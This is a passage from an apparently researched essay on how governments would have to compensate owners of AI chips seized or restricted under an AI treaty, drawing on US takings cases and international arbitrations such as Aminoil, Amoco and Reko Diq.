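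Marshall noted that market value works best for merchandise and other goods that sell readily. A common Nvidia chip with an active second-hand market fits that description. A custom chip that its designer has never sold, or a complete cluster of 100,000 chips, might not. Even then, the owner would not automatically receive replacement cost. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court suggested that a court could use such property's value to its owner as evidence of its value to other people with the same rights.

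In the landfill case, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor and one colleague would have gone further for local governments. They thought market value manifestly unjust if it fell well short of a city's loss and the city had to buy a substitute to keep an essential service running. A public hospital that used its own cluster to read scans could try this argument. A private company would have little chance with it, because the camps decision had already denied private owners replacement cost.

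The government may also replace property in kind. In the 1920s it built a reservoir that flooded three-quarters of American Falls, Idaho, and it moved most of the town across the river. Stevens read the resulting case as permission to give Duncanville a new landfill instead of cash. On that reading, a government could offer equivalent computing capacity in a monitored facility, which resembles what some of the AI proposals suggest for small owners. Congress can also pay more than the Constitution requires, as it does with relocation assistance for people displaced by federal projects. It could therefore promise replacement cost in a statute implementing a chip treaty, even though no court would order it.

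### Corn and tolls

In *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court listed the losses that an ordinary award leaves out, including future profits, moving costs and goodwill (the value of customers' habit of coming back). Justice Owen Roberts admitted that any owner would consider these losses before agreeing to sell, and that making an owner whole would mean paying for them. But he thought the courts were right to exclude them.

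The rule can leave owners with large uncompensated losses. During the First World War the government took 440 acres in Maryland for the Army's Aberdeen Proving Ground. The owners used the land to grow and can a special grade of corn. Quimbee, which summarizes cases for law students, reports that they received $76,000 for the land and claimed another $100,000 for the business, because they could find no other land that suited the crop. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), the U.S. Supreme Court refused the claim. Justice Louis Brandeis called the destruction of the business "an unintended incident of the taking of land".

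An older case seems to point the other way. The Monongahela Navigation Company built seven locks and dams on the river south of Pittsburgh, and Pennsylvania allowed it to charge tolls. Congress had made federal money for works upstream conditional on the company building the seventh lock, which it finished in 1884. In 1888 Congress decided to buy that lock for no more than $161,733.13. If the company refused to sell, the government was to take the lock through the courts, which were to ignore the tolls when valuing it.

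The trial judge followed these instructions and valued the lock at $209,000. The company had offered to prove that it was worth at least $450,000 with its present and future tolls included. In *Monongahela Navigation Co. v. United States* (1893), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the valuation had to include the tolls. Justice David Brewer reasoned that the value of such property depends more on what it earns than on what it cost to build. He also pointed out that the government could collect the same tolls once it had the lock.

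Brewer did not endorse the company's valuation of $450,000, and he might have found it hard to do so. The company offered to prove that the lock had earned a little over $2,800 a year in tolls, so that valuation was about 160 times annual receipts. Almost all of the claimed value depended on coal mines that the company expected to open nearby.

The rulings on the corn and the tolls can be reconciled, because a buyer of the lock would also have acquired the right to charge for using it, whereas a buyer of the Maryland farm would not have acquired the canning business. A chip whose three-year rental contract passes to the next owner should therefore be worth more than the same chip without a contract, and a court should count the difference. It would probably not count the reputation of the cloud company that signed the contract, because that stays with the company.

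Under *Monongahela*, Congress also cannot reduce what it owes by choosing a lower measure of value. Brewer held that the legislature decides what property to take, but the courts decide what compensation is just. If a statute set compensation for chips at book value and their market value was higher, the owners could sue for the difference.

### Taking property for a few years

General Motors had a 20-year lease on a Chicago warehouse, which it had fitted out to store car parts. In June 1942 the government took about 93,000 square feet of it for a year. A jury awarded the company $38,597.86, based on the long-lease rent for bare floor space. General Motors still owed its landlord about $40,000 for that year. It also offered to prove that it had spent more than $46,000 moving its stock and lost more than $31,000 in dismantled fixtures.

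The Supreme Court held that the jury should have used the rent that a sitting tenant would charge someone who wanted the building for a short time. Such a tenant would ask for more than the usual rate to cover the trouble of moving out, so the moving costs were evidence of that rent. The government also had to pay separately for the ruined fixtures. Otherwise, Justice Owen Roberts warned, the government could take almost anything a year at a time and pay next to nothing for it. He still excluded the company's lost profits and goodwill.

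*Kimball* relaxed that exclusion four years later. In November 1942 the Army took over a family-owned laundry in Omaha and ran it for military personnel, keeping most of the 180 employees and one of the owners as manager. The family could not serve its customers elsewhere, so it suspended the business until the Army left in March 1946. A jury awarded $70,000 a year in rent, $252,000 in all, and $45,776.03 for damage beyond ordinary wear. The family received nothing for its "trade routes", meaning its customer lists and its hold on them.

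The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the government had to pay for the temporary use of the routes if the family could prove that a buyer would pay for them. Frankfurter, writing for the majority, explained that courts normally refuse such claims because an owner who loses a building for good can use the money to open elsewhere and keep the customers. The laundry could not do that, because the Army was renewing its occupation a year at a time. If the family had built a second laundry, it might soon have had two, with too little business for both.

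Frankfurter suggested several ways to value the routes. The most general was to look for excess income, meaning whatever the business earned above a normal return on its physical property. The laundry had earned an average of $39,375 a year before the war. The family valued its plant at about $650,000, which made the return only 6% and left little or no excess. One of the government's experts valued the plant at $455,000, which would leave an excess of about $12,000 a year to attribute to the customers if 6% was a normal return. The family's high valuation of the plant therefore undermined its claim for goodwill. A cloud company would face the same trade-off, since the more it claims for its chips, the less of its profit it can attribute to anything else.

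Douglas, dissenting, called it a mystery why the government should pay for lost customers when it takes a plant for three years but not when it takes the plant permanently. He also pointed out that the Army never used the routes and had no way to. Frankfurter answered that compensation depends on the owner's loss, not the government's gain. That answers the objection about use, but the first objection is still a good one, because a rule that pays for lost customers only in temporary takings gives the government a reason to make its takings permanent.

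### When nobody can rebuild

Frankfurter's account of the normal rule depends on the owner being free to start again. Under the limits on chip sales and production in MIRI's draft, a cloud company that received $12,000 for each chip would still have its customer list but might have no lawful way to serve those customers.

*Kimball* gives such a company a good argument. Frankfurter wrote that a taking is compensable if its "inevitable effect" is to deprive the owner of the business's value as a going concern. He relied on waterworks cases, in which a city that takes over a water company has to pay for the business as well as the pipes because the old owner could not profitably lay a second set. He also compared the Army's occupation to a promise by the laundry not to operate anywhere else in Omaha. A ban on buying chips would impose much the same restraint by law, nationwide.

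The government could cite *Mitchell* in reply, whose facts are uncomfortably close. The corn growers could not start again because the proving ground had taken both their farm and the other available land suited to their crop, yet they received nothing for the business. Frankfurter did not overrule *Mitchell*, and he limited his own holding to temporary takings.

The government could also treat the purchase and the ban as separate acts. It would owe market value for the chips it took, but the ban would apply to everyone, including people who had never owned a chip. Frankfurter himself wrote that owners must bear losses caused by the police power (the government's general power to regulate for health and safety) as part of the burden of citizenship.

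Under current law the government would probably win this dispute if it bought the chips permanently, but the reasons behind the precedent apply less well here. Frankfurter defended the rule partly because most owners can take their customers elsewhere, and partly because the loss is speculative when they can't. If the law forbids every replacement, nobody needs to speculate about whether the owner will find one. The $24,900 of expected income from the hypothetical chip exceeds its market price by $12,900, which is more than the market price itself. To recover any of that difference, the owner would have to show how much a buyer would have paid for the business before anyone expected the treaty.

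### Raisins, and the difference between seizing and restricting

The camps, the lock and the laundry were all fixed in place, but an AI chip is movable. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government owes compensation for movable goods on the same terms as for land. A federal programme meant to keep raisin prices stable required growers to hand over part of their crop in some years without payment. The share was 47% in 2002–03 and 30% in 2003–04. The Horne family refused and turned away the collection trucks. The government fined them $483,843.53, the market value of the missing raisins, and added a penalty of just over $200,000, but the Court cancelled both.

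The growers were entitled to any profit left after the government sold the raisins and paid its expenses, though in one of the two years there was none. Chief Justice John Roberts held that the government had still taken the raisins. If a government seized chips and promised the owners a share of any resale proceeds, that would also be a taking, and the promise would affect only how much compensation the government still owed.

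The decision is much less helpful to owners who keep their chips. John Roberts accepted that a limit on how many raisins growers may produce could cost them as much as a seizure. But a seizure is automatically a taking, while courts judge a limit by its economic effect, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. In an earlier case, the Court had warned owners of movable property that new regulation might make it worthless. The government would therefore probably not have to pay owners if it banned training runs above a certain size, because they would keep their chips and could use them for other work.

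A government could cross the line by using the chips itself. Suppose it requisitioned the invented chip for its own research and promised to return it. Under *General Motors* it would owe what the owner would charge for a short rental. That would be at least the $10,000 a year the owner would otherwise earn, plus something for moving customers' work elsewhere and back. After about 14 months the rent would exceed the $12,000 for which the government could have bought the chip, whereas the rent on a warehouse would take many years to exceed its purchase price.

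The laundry's owners had asked instead for the fall in the property's market value between the day the Army arrived and the day it left. Frankfurter rejected this measure because an owner whose building held its value would receive nothing. Chips lose value, but the measure could still underpay their owners. If a chip's resale price fell from $12,000 to $5,000 over two years, the owner would receive $7,000 instead of about $20,000 in rent.

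Rent would also be a practical measure if a court found that a limit on use had gone too far. The first section imagined a training ban that cut a chip's rent from $10,000 a year to $6,000. The government could pay the $4,000 difference each year, just as the Army's rent fell due at each renewal, and nobody would have to forecast three years of income. But once the ban covered everyone, no unrestricted chips would be left on the market to show what the higher rent would have been, so after a year or two the comparison would depend on old prices.

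Many companies keep their own servers in a rented data hall. If the government requisitioned the hall for two years, the tenant could, under *General Motors*, use its moving costs as evidence that the government owed it a higher rent, and claim separately for any cooling equipment that the move ruined. If the government bought the servers but not the hall, the tenant might owe years of rent on an empty room. A court would probably treat that rent as an ordinary side effect of a sale, for which owners receive nothing.

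The law is less settled on what the government owes when it destroys property. Brewer observed that the government was taking the Monongahela lock to use it, and he left open what it would owe if it only ordered the company to remove an obstruction. Owen Roberts wrote in 1945 that "destruction is tantamount to taking", but he was discussing fixtures that a company had to tear out so the government could move in. In *Horne*, Justice Clarence Thomas doubted whether the government takes property for "public use" unless it uses the property or gives the public a right to use it. No other justice joined him, but on his view a programme that crushed working chips might be unconstitutional even if the government paid for them.

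### Benefits to the owner

The government also argued that the Hornes had benefited from the raisin programme, because it was supposed to raise prices, and that a court should subtract this benefit from the payment. It expected the result to show that the Hornes had made a net gain. The Court rejected the argument by five votes and used the market value that the government had calculated for the fine.

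Justice Stephen Breyer and two colleagues would have sent the case back to calculate any compensation due. They relied on a line of land cases that began in 1897. Under those cases, if the government takes a strip of a farm for a road that makes the rest of the farm more valuable, it may subtract the increase from what it owes for the strip. Breyer saw no reason to treat raisins differently. John Roberts replied that the land cases do not create a general exception for the benefits of regulation, though he did not explain very clearly which benefits the government may subtract.

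The disagreement could matter a great deal if an owner had to surrender only some of its chips under a treaty. Suppose a company with 100 chips worth $12,000 each had to surrender 40, and the resulting shortage raised the price of the other 60 to $16,000 each. The majority's approach would give the company $480,000 for the 40 chips. Breyer's would subtract the $240,000 gain on the other 60, leaving a payment of $240,000.

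A government could not reduce the compensation it owes by arguing that the treaty would make chip owners, like everyone else, safer. Brewer ruled out deductions for benefits that an owner shares with the whole public, at least where the government takes all of a property. Breyer's cases allow somewhat broader deductions when the government takes only part, but they concern increases in the market value of what the owner keeps. Greater public safety would not necessarily make the remaining chips worth more.

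### Shares and secrets

Two American arguments from 2026 apply the Takings Clause directly to AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the federal government take 50% of the stock of the major AI producers through what he called a one-time tax. He argued that the companies had built their models from humanity's collective knowledge, mostly without paying for it. Law professor Ilya Somin replied in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, that the plan was plainly a taking.

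Somin argues that taking half of a company is still a taking, since the Supreme Court once required compensation even for a cable box on a landlord's roof. He thinks calling the plan a tax doesn't change this, because its purpose was to gain control of the companies as well as money. He also objects that nearly every product builds on other people's knowledge, so the same reasoning would justify confiscating a house or a refrigerator.

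Somin's case against transferring shares without compensation is strong, and it would apply equally to chips. It is less helpful to owners who keep their chips under supervision. If loss of control were enough to count as a taking, much of MIRI's draft would require compensation. But Somin's answer to the dangers of AI is to restrict dangerous uses, which the government can often do without paying compensation. He also notes that a government can acquire stakes through subsidies and regulatory pressure, as the Trump administration did with Intel, and he considers that less obviously unconstitutional.

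The other argument is that disclosure rules take companies' trade secrets without compensation. Elon Musk's company xAI made this argument in December 2025, when it sued to block a California law that makes AI developers publish general information about their training data. A federal court refused to suspend the law in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that the law threatened any secrets, and xAI appealed. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, expects more such claims as disclosure rules become more detailed. AI companies depend heavily on trade secrets, which lose their legal protection once the public knows them.

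The leading case on trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the Supreme Court held that they can be private property. A pesticide maker had given the Environmental Protection Agency confidential data while a statute promised to keep it secret, so the agency could not use the data to approve competitors' products without paying compensation. Inspectors under a chip treaty might learn how a company trains its models. The treaty would probably have to promise confidentiality, and that promise could make the government liable if the secrets got out.

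A secret is much harder to value than a chip, because its owner has usually never sold it. The pesticide law sent disputes over value to arbitration first, with the courts as a last resort, and the Supreme Court approved this arrangement. Musser recommends that AI laws do the same. An appeals court struck down an entire Massachusetts law on tobacco ingredients because it gave companies no way to claim compensation. Federal laws are less likely to be struck down for this reason, since owners can usually sue the United States for compensation under a general statute, the Tucker Act. Arbitrators who know the industry could still help price custom chips and customer lists, while ordinary chips could be valued at a published market price.

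Musser also points out that governments sometimes owe nothing for property they take in an emergency, and that states have more freedom when they regulate to protect public health. A government that believed AI threatened human survival would make both arguments. No court has tested them on AI, and an emergency does not always excuse payment. The United States took the tug and the pepper during a world war and still had to pay for both.

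## Kuwait and Aminoil: book value against lost profits

A foreign company that lost its chips might be able to take its claim to international arbitrators instead of the local courts. Arbitrators have more freedom than American judges to choose a measure of value, because the texts they apply usually describe compensation with an adjective and don't specify a method. Kuwait took over the oil concession of the American Independent Oil Company (Aminoil) in 1977. In the arbitration that followed, Kuwait offered net book value, while Aminoil claimed the profits it had expected to earn until 2008.

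### The Hull formula and Resolution 1803

In 1938 Mexico nationalised its foreign-owned oil fields. The US Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, insisted that international law required Mexico to pay "prompt, adequate, and effective" compensation. Lawyers call this standard the Hull formula. Countries whose companies invest abroad have usually taken "adequate" to mean full value.

Many poorer and newly independent countries wanted to pay less. In December 1962 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 1803, under which a state that nationalises property must pay "appropriate compensation", in accordance with its own rules and with international law. Mann (1990), in *The Aminoil Arbitration*, called the reference to the state's own rules the most unfortunate feature of the resolution. A state could use it to write a low price into its own law. In 1974 the General Assembly went further, adopting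 a charter that left disputes over compensation to the law and courts of the state that took the property, unless the parties freely agreed otherwise. Industrialised countries did not support that text, and several arbitrators have refused to treat it as binding.

MIRI's draft treaty on AI also uses the word "appropriate" for compensation. The arbitrators in *Government of the State of Kuwait v. The American Independent Oil Company* (1982) observed that some governments treated "appropriate" compensation as almost symbolic, while others equated it with what a state owes for an illegal seizure. They decided to look at the circumstances of each case instead of debating the word. If an AI treaty required only "appropriate" compensation, its arbitrators would be free to do the same.

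### The factory at Chorzów

The distinction between compensation for legal and illegal seizures comes from a 1928 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. Poland had illegally taken a German-owned factory at Chorzów in 1922, and the Court held that it had to "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act". If Poland had been entitled to take the factory and had merely failed to pay, it would have owed only the factory's value on the day of the taking, plus interest.

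The Court asked its experts for two figures. The first was the factory's value in July 1922, plus the profits it would have made from then until the judgment. The second was what the factory would have been worth at the time of the judgment if the owners had kept it, plus any profit not already spent on upkeep and growth. In *Amoco International Finance Corp. v. Iran* (1987), the Iran-US Claims Tribunal examined these questions closely and concluded that two well-made studies should reach the same sum.

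The two questions have the same answer for chips only if the experts account for wear. Suppose a government takes the hypothetical chip from the first section when its used price is $12,000. Arbitrators rule two years later, by which time the chip would have earned $20,000 in rent and would sell for $5,000. If the taking was lawful, the owner receives $12,000 plus interest. If it was unlawful, the answer to the second question is $5,000 plus $20,000, or $25,000. The answer to the first is $12,000 plus $20,000, or $32,000. This is $7,000 too much because the chip would have lost that much value while earning the rent, so the experts would have to subtract the loss from the profit.

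A finding that the taking was unlawful could therefore double the compensation owed for a chip. Some of the largest awards in the oil industry also came with such findings. Arbitrators awarded ConocoPhillips $8.4 billion for unlawful expropriation by Venezuela, according to IISD's *ICSID tribunal awards ConocoPhillips USD 8.7 billion plus interest*.

### The end of a sixty-year concession

Kuwait's ruler granted Aminoil a sixty-year oil concession in June 1948. When the concession expired, the company was to hand over its wells, refinery and equipment free of charge. In Article 17, the ruler promised not to annul the agreement by legislation or "by any other act whatever". The oil was heavy and sulphurous, and Aminoil produced only about 2.5% of Kuwait's output in 1972. The tobacco company R.J. Reynolds had bought the whole business, including some operations in South America, for $40 million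 in 1970.

Oil-exporting countries took control of prices in 1973, and the official price quadrupled the next year. Aminoil's annual profit rose from about $4 million in 1973 to $40.6 million in 1976, according to the arbitrators' statement of facts, published separately in *Kuwait v. The American Independent Oil Company (AMINOIL)* (1982). Kuwait considered much of this a windfall. It wanted the company to accept terms close to the Abu Dhabi formula, which Gulf states had agreed in late 1974 and which set a 20% royalty and an 85% tax rate. Aminoil replied that it would lose money on every barrel.

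By spring 1977 the company was asking for terms that would leave it $18 million to $20 million a year, and Kuwait was offering $7.5 million. The talks failed. On 19 September Kuwait ended the concession by decree and took over all of Aminoil's operations there.

A three-member tribunal in Paris found the takeover lawful despite Article 17. In its view, a state can promise not to nationalise a business, but the promise has to be explicit and should cover only a fairly short period. One arbitrator, Gerald Fitzmaurice, thought that Article 17 plainly forbade any early termination and so made the takeover unlawful, though he accepted the final sum. A data-centre company that relies on a general promise of stable rules would be in much the same position as Aminoil.

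Aminoil also complained of discrimination, because Kuwait had not nationalised a Japanese-owned offshore company. The arbitrators replied that a government with a coherent policy may nationalise in stages as it acquires the staff and skills to run what it takes. This helps the drafters of a chip treaty. Under MIRI's plan, inspectors would reach the largest clusters first and the smallest up to two years later. That schedule also has a practical reason, so it would probably not count as discrimination.

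### Kuwait's case for book value

Libya's prime minister explained net book value with an example during the country's oil nationalisations in the early 1970s. If a company had spent 100 million dinars and had already recovered 60 million, he said, the state owed it 40 million. On this view, the company gets back its unrecovered spending, and the state keeps the oil and the future profits.

Several governments in the Middle East and elsewhere nationalised oil concessions between 1971 and 1977, and the companies settled for compensation based on book value. Kuwait argued that these settlements had created a customary rule for the oil industry, a *lex petrolea*.

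The arbitrators gave two reasons for disagreeing. The first was that the settlements were often package deals, in which a company accepted a low payment for its assets and also received a service contract or a long-term supply of oil. Large companies might reasonably prefer good relations with an oil state to a fair price for their wells. Aminoil was much smaller, and Kuwait had cut all ties with it and given it no such contract. The second reason was that custom becomes law only when states follow it because they believe the law requires it. The oil companies had given in to economic and political pressure, and although this may have been wise, it did not show what the law was.

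Aminoil's conduct in 1977 supports the first reason. While the two sides were discussing a contract under which Aminoil would market Kuwait's oil, the company valued its Kuwaiti assets at $44.6 million, net of liabilities. It was prepared to give them up and pay Kuwait another $5 million to settle past claims. That offer is a poor guide to what the concession was worth. Similarly, a cloud company might accept book value for its chips if the government also hired it to run a monitored data centre, but that price would be a poor guide to what the government owed other owners.

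The phrase *lex petrolea* stayed in use after Kuwait's argument failed. *International Arbitration of Petroleum Disputes* (Bishop, 1998) used it to mean the law that lawyers can draw from published arbitral awards. Most of those awards have been unfavourable to book value.

The arbitrators also objected to net book value on accounting grounds. They thought it suitable for a recent investment whose original cost was still close to its replacement cost, but many of Aminoil's assets were much older, and its refinery had opened in 1958. Suppose a refinery cost $30 million in 1958, had a life of 30 years, and would cost $60 million to build in 1977. After 19 years its book value would be $11 million. Its depreciated replacement cost would be $22 million, because 11 of its 30 years remained and the price of a new one had doubled. The whole difference is due to inflation, and an owner paid $11 million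 could replace only half of what it had lost.

### Aminoil's forecast

Aminoil claimed $2,587 million for the loss of the concession and offered two discounted cash flow (DCF) calculations. The first added up the discounted profits expected until 2008. It left out the wells and refinery because Kuwait would have received those free when the concession ended. The second counted only about ten years of profits and then added the value of the assets.

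The arbitrators had no objection in principle to either method. They tolerated speculative forecasts because they thought every method of valuation was speculative. But they objected to Aminoil's assumption that the financial terms of 1961 would last until 2008, since the company had accepted much heavier payments in 1973 and had later conceded in negotiations that it should pay even more.

The arbitrators also objected to the level of profit. Both sides had said that compensation should reflect Aminoil's "legitimate expectations". The arbitrators looked for these in the company's own letters and agreements, and found that for years it had asked for a reasonable rate of return, not whatever the market would yield. A clause in the 1973 agreement even said that future talks should leave the company a reasonable opportunity to earn such a return on its capital. Because the arbitrators held Aminoil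 to what it had asked for, forecasts of future oil prices no longer mattered very much.

This reasoning might not transfer to chips. Cloud companies do not normally tell governments they would be content with a modest profit, and the Iran-US Claims Tribunal later attributed the profit allowance in *Aminoil* to what those particular parties had agreed. But a company might create a similar expectation if it accepted a cap on its profits in return for public money or cheap electricity.

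### How the tribunal reached $180 million

The arbitrators valued Aminoil's physical assets at depreciated replacement cost. Because they thought a working business was worth more than the sum of its parts, they separately valued the business as a source of profit, based on a reasonable return, and added the two figures. *Aminoil Revisited* (Hunter and Sinclair, 2005) sets out the main sums. Hunter had been one of Kuwait's lawyers.

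| Step | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Aminoil's assets and business | 206 |
| Less what Aminoil owed Kuwait | −123 |
| Balance in September 1977 | 83 |
| Interest at 7.5% and inflation at 10% a year, compounded | +97 |
| Total paid in 1982 | 180 |

The last step is a single multiplication. Over the roughly 4.8 years until payment,

83 × (1 + 0.075 + 0.10)⁴·⁸ ≈ 180

The value in the first line is about 8% of what Aminoil claimed for the concession, but more than four times the company's own 1977 figure for its net assets.

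The $123 million debt also depended partly on the reasonable return. The arbitrators set the return at $10 million a year, between Kuwait's last offer and Aminoil's request. Under their version of the Abu Dhabi formula, Aminoil owed Kuwait the profits it could have earned above that level before the takeover. A lower return would therefore have both reduced the value of Aminoil's business and increased its debt.

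Nobody outside the tribunal knows how much of the $206 million was for the assets and how much for the business. The arbitrators wrote that they would use a somewhat more generous return for compensation than for the debt, but they did not say how many years of that return they counted. If they allowed $10 million a year for ten years, discounted at 10%, the business would account for about $61 million and the assets for $145 million. If they counted all 31 remaining years, the business would account for about $95 million and the assets for $111 million. Hunter and Sinclair note that Mann read the award as giving nothing for lost profits over the rest of the concession, but other scholars think it included some.

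Adding the value of the assets to the lost profits is open to question, because the profit came from using the assets. An owner can fairly receive ten years of profit plus the value that the assets will still have after those ten years, but the arbitrators valued the assets on the day Kuwait took them. If a tribunal did this with the invented chip, it would add a depreciated replacement cost of $10,000 to the $24,900 value of three years' rent. The owner would receive $34,900, although that rent was all the income the chip would ever earn.

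A small return would make the error smaller. If the arbitrators allowed only 10% a year for three years on the chip's $10,000 replacement cost, they would add about $2,500 and arrive at $12,500. That is close to the used price of $12,000, but only because of the numbers chosen for this example.

Interest and inflation account for more than half of the final payment. The arbitrators reasoned that an oil company has to reinvest elsewhere when a concession ends, so it needs money with the same purchasing power as the capital it lost. They also pointed out that Kuwait had protected itself in the same way. The 1948 concession had tied Aminoil's payments to the price of gold, and later agreements linked oil prices to a basket of currencies.

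Mann and another arbitration lawyer, Alan Redfern, criticised the separate allowance for inflation. They argued that rising prices belong in the replacement value of the assets, and that interest should compensate only for late payment. The arbitrators' approach makes sense if 7.5% was meant as a return above inflation, but they did not explain where the figure came from. At 7.5% alone, the payment would have been about $117 million, so the inflation allowance added about $63 million.

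The argument about inflation would be harder to make for chips. General prices may rise while a treaty body decides what to pay, but the price of a given amount of computing has usually fallen. An owner who received the chip's 2026 value in 2031, with no adjustment, might still be able to buy a better chip if the treaty allowed it. The owner would still be due interest for having gone without the money.

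### Amoco and Phillips

The same argument recurred at the Iran-US Claims Tribunal, which the two countries set up in 1981 to settle claims that followed the Iranian revolution. Amoco owned half of Khemco, a company that made sulphur and liquid fuels from natural gas in Iran. Amoco wanted a discounted cash flow (DCF) valuation. Iran replied that a lawful taking required only net book value, with nothing for future profits, because a state should not have to return more than it had gained.

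The judges found the taking lawful but rejected Iran's conclusion. A treaty between the two countries promised owners "the full equivalent of the property taken". The judges accepted that book value was easy to establish objectively, but objected that a company is more than its equipment and stock. It may also have contracts, patents, know-how, customers and commercial prospects, and an owner should receive their value even if they do not appear in the accounts. They decided that Iran owed Amoco half of Khemco's value as a going concern.

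They refused to calculate that value by DCF because they thought it would make lost profits all of the compensation and invite speculation. They relied on the Chorzów judgment, in which the Court had counted "future prospects" as part of the factory's value but had asked about lost profits separately. From this they inferred that prospects and profits were different, and that a state had to pay for lost profits only if the taking was unlawful.

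The inference is weak. In the Chorzów questions, the separate item was profit between the taking and the judgment. The prospects were whatever made the factory valuable to a buyer in 1922, who would pay for them because they were expected to produce profit. A DCF calculation is one way to value those prospects. The owner is compensated twice only if a tribunal adds the result to the market value. In *Concurring Opinion of Judge Brower (1987)*, the American judge, Charles Brower, agreed with the fundamental result, that Amoco should receive the full value of its rights as of July 1979. He joined the award partly to form the necessary majority.

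Two years later, in *Phillips Petroleum v. Iran* (1989), another chamber of the tribunal took a different view and accepted DCF as a central method for finding the full equivalent of the rights Phillips had lost under an offshore oil agreement. After making large adjustments to the company's calculations and considering the other circumstances, the chamber awarded $55 million, with simple interest at 10% a year from the loss in September 1979. Nearly ten years of interest at that rate would almost double the award, while the 17.5% compound rate from *Aminoil* would have increased it almost fivefold.

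Phillips is the better guide for an established cloud company, because the judges could test a forecast, correct it and still use it. A chip also needs a much shorter forecast. Aminoil had to predict the oil market over 31 years, whereas the invented chip has three years of rent left. The rent may still be very hard to predict, but the arbitrators can at least compare the forecast with signed contracts. The owner of an unfinished cluster has no such record, like the owner of a mine that has never produced anything.

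The tribunal never fully settled whether international law requires full or only appropriate compensation, and its judges were still divided over this in 1994. In *Separate Opinion of Richard C. Allison* (1994), Allison agreed that the owners of a 19% share in an Iranian company should receive full compensation, but he did not accept all of his colleagues' reasoning.

### Would book value work for chips?

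Book value has advantages for a treaty body that has to pay thousands of owners. It is cheap to check, and owners can't easily inflate it after the event because they have already reported the figures to shareholders, lenders or tax officials. The *Aminoil* arbitrators' exception for recent investments covers much AI hardware, since many chips are new. For a chip bought three months ago, book value and replacement cost may be almost the same.

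Book value causes problems once a chip is a little older, because it depends on the owner's depreciation schedule. A cautious company that wrote its chips off over three years would receive less than a competitor that bought identical chips on the same day and wrote them off over six. A fully depreciated chip has a book value of zero or close to it, though it may still earn rent. A company that designs its own chips would also receive less, because its accounts record what the chips cost to make, without the profit margin that other companies pay to Nvidia.

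Aminoil's owner objected to book value because inflation had made it too low. For many chips, book value would instead be too high. In the first section's example, the chip had a book value of $20,000 but a used price of $12,000, because faster machines had appeared before the accountants had written the old one down. If the government paid book value, the taxpayer would overpay by two-thirds. In a shortage, book value could again be too low. If used chips rose to $25,000, the accounts would still show $20,000, since book value normally does not rise with the market. Cors's tug had likewise risen in value above what he spent on it, even by the government's estimate.

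Net book value also leaves out most of what the judges in *Amoco* wanted to include, such as customer contracts and the know-how to run a cluster well. Owners lose most from this omission when they cannot start again elsewhere, as with the laundry in Omaha.

Book value may be more useful for a first payment than for a final one. A government could pay most of book value within weeks of taking a chip, using the last audited accounts from before the treaty was public, so that nobody could lengthen a depreciation schedule to raise the claim. Arbitrators could then decide the market value and order payment of the difference. For older chips, the first payment should probably be well below book value, because some owners would otherwise have to pay money back, as the landowners at Boomtown did.

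## Pakistan's Reko Diq mine: paying for profits never earned

Aminoil and Phillips had produced oil for years, so arbitrators could compare their forecasts with real earnings. The company that explored Reko Diq, a copper and gold deposit in Balochistan, Pakistan, had never sold any metal from it. The company had invested just over $240 million in exploration when the authorities refused it a mining lease. In 2019 arbitrators valued its loss, before interest, at $4.087 billion, about 17 times what it had invested.

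### The refused lease

Two mining companies, Antofagasta and Barrick Gold, bought Tethyan Copper Company in 2006 and owned it as a joint venture. Tethyan held 75% of the project, and the province of Balochistan held the rest. In August 2010 Tethyan gave the province a feasibility study for a mine that would operate for 56 years. It applied for a lease in February 2011, and the licensing authority rejected the application on 15 November 2011.

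Tethyan took Pakistan to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), the World Bank's arbitration centre. The arbitrators found that the province had refused the lease so that it could develop the deposit itself, and that this was an unlawful expropriation under a treaty between Australia and Pakistan. ICSID's *Tethyan Copper Company Pty Limited v. Islamic Republic of Pakistan* (2019) then set the amount Pakistan owed. Both sides agreed that compensation should be based on market value on the day of the refusal, so the arbitrators did not have to choose between the treaty's own rule and the *Chorzów* standard.

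Tethyan claimed $8,490 million, and the arbitrators cut this by about half. The interest and costs below come from Debevoise & Plimpton (2019), the law firm that represented Tethyan.

| Step | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Tethyan's valuation of its share | 8,490 |
| Higher royalties than Tethyan assumed | −287 |
| Risk that the lease would not be renewed on the same terms | −744.5 |
| Risk that political violence would close the mine | −711.5 |
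| Community programmes | −100 |
| Uncertain copper, gold and oil prices | −2,430 |
| Uncertain construction costs | −130 |
| Value in November 2011 | 4,087 |
| Interest up to the award | +1,753 |
| Legal and arbitration costs | +62 |
| Total | about 5,900 |

Pakistan never paid the full award. In 2022 it settled with both owners and revived the project. Antofagasta left with $900 million, less than a third of its half of the award. Barrick took half of the new venture, and Balochistan and Pakistani state companies took the other half. The settlement is a poor guide to what the lease was worth in 2011 because Barrick received a continuing business as well as an end to the dispute. The oil settlements of the 1970s were poor guides in *Aminoil* for the same reason.

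### One discount rate or many adjustments

A conventional discounted cash flow (DCF) valuation uses one discount rate to cover both delay and risk. Because the rate compounds, distant income loses almost all its value. At 12% a year, $100 expected in year 40 is worth about $1.07 today. Graham Davis, Tethyan's valuation expert, argued that this method exaggerates the risk of a long-lived mine. Copper prices swing widely but tend to return to a long-run level, so the price in year 40 is not vastly harder to predict than the price in year 20.

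Davis used what the parties called the "modern DCF" method, which deducts for each risk where it arises.

1. He replaced forecasts of metal and oil prices with prices from futures and forward markets, where traders agree today on a price for later delivery. Someone who promises to buy copper in five years at a fixed price takes the risk that copper will then be worth less, and will normally want a discount for taking it. The agreed price therefore already includes a deduction for risk. Davis had market prices for up to ten years ahead and used formulas to extend them over the rest of the mine's life.
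2. He adjusted separately for risks that could only do harm, such as a terrorist attack. He assumed a 0.5% chance each year that the mine would close for good, which works out at about one chance in four over 56 years. This alone took $1.4 billion off the value, and an allowance for delays took off another $1.3 billion.
3. He simulated a very large number of possible price paths, with the taxes due and the managers' responses in each, and averaged the results.
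4. He discounted the average at the risk-free rate, the yield on US Treasury bonds, which was about 3%. At that rate, $100 in year 40 is worth about $31 today.

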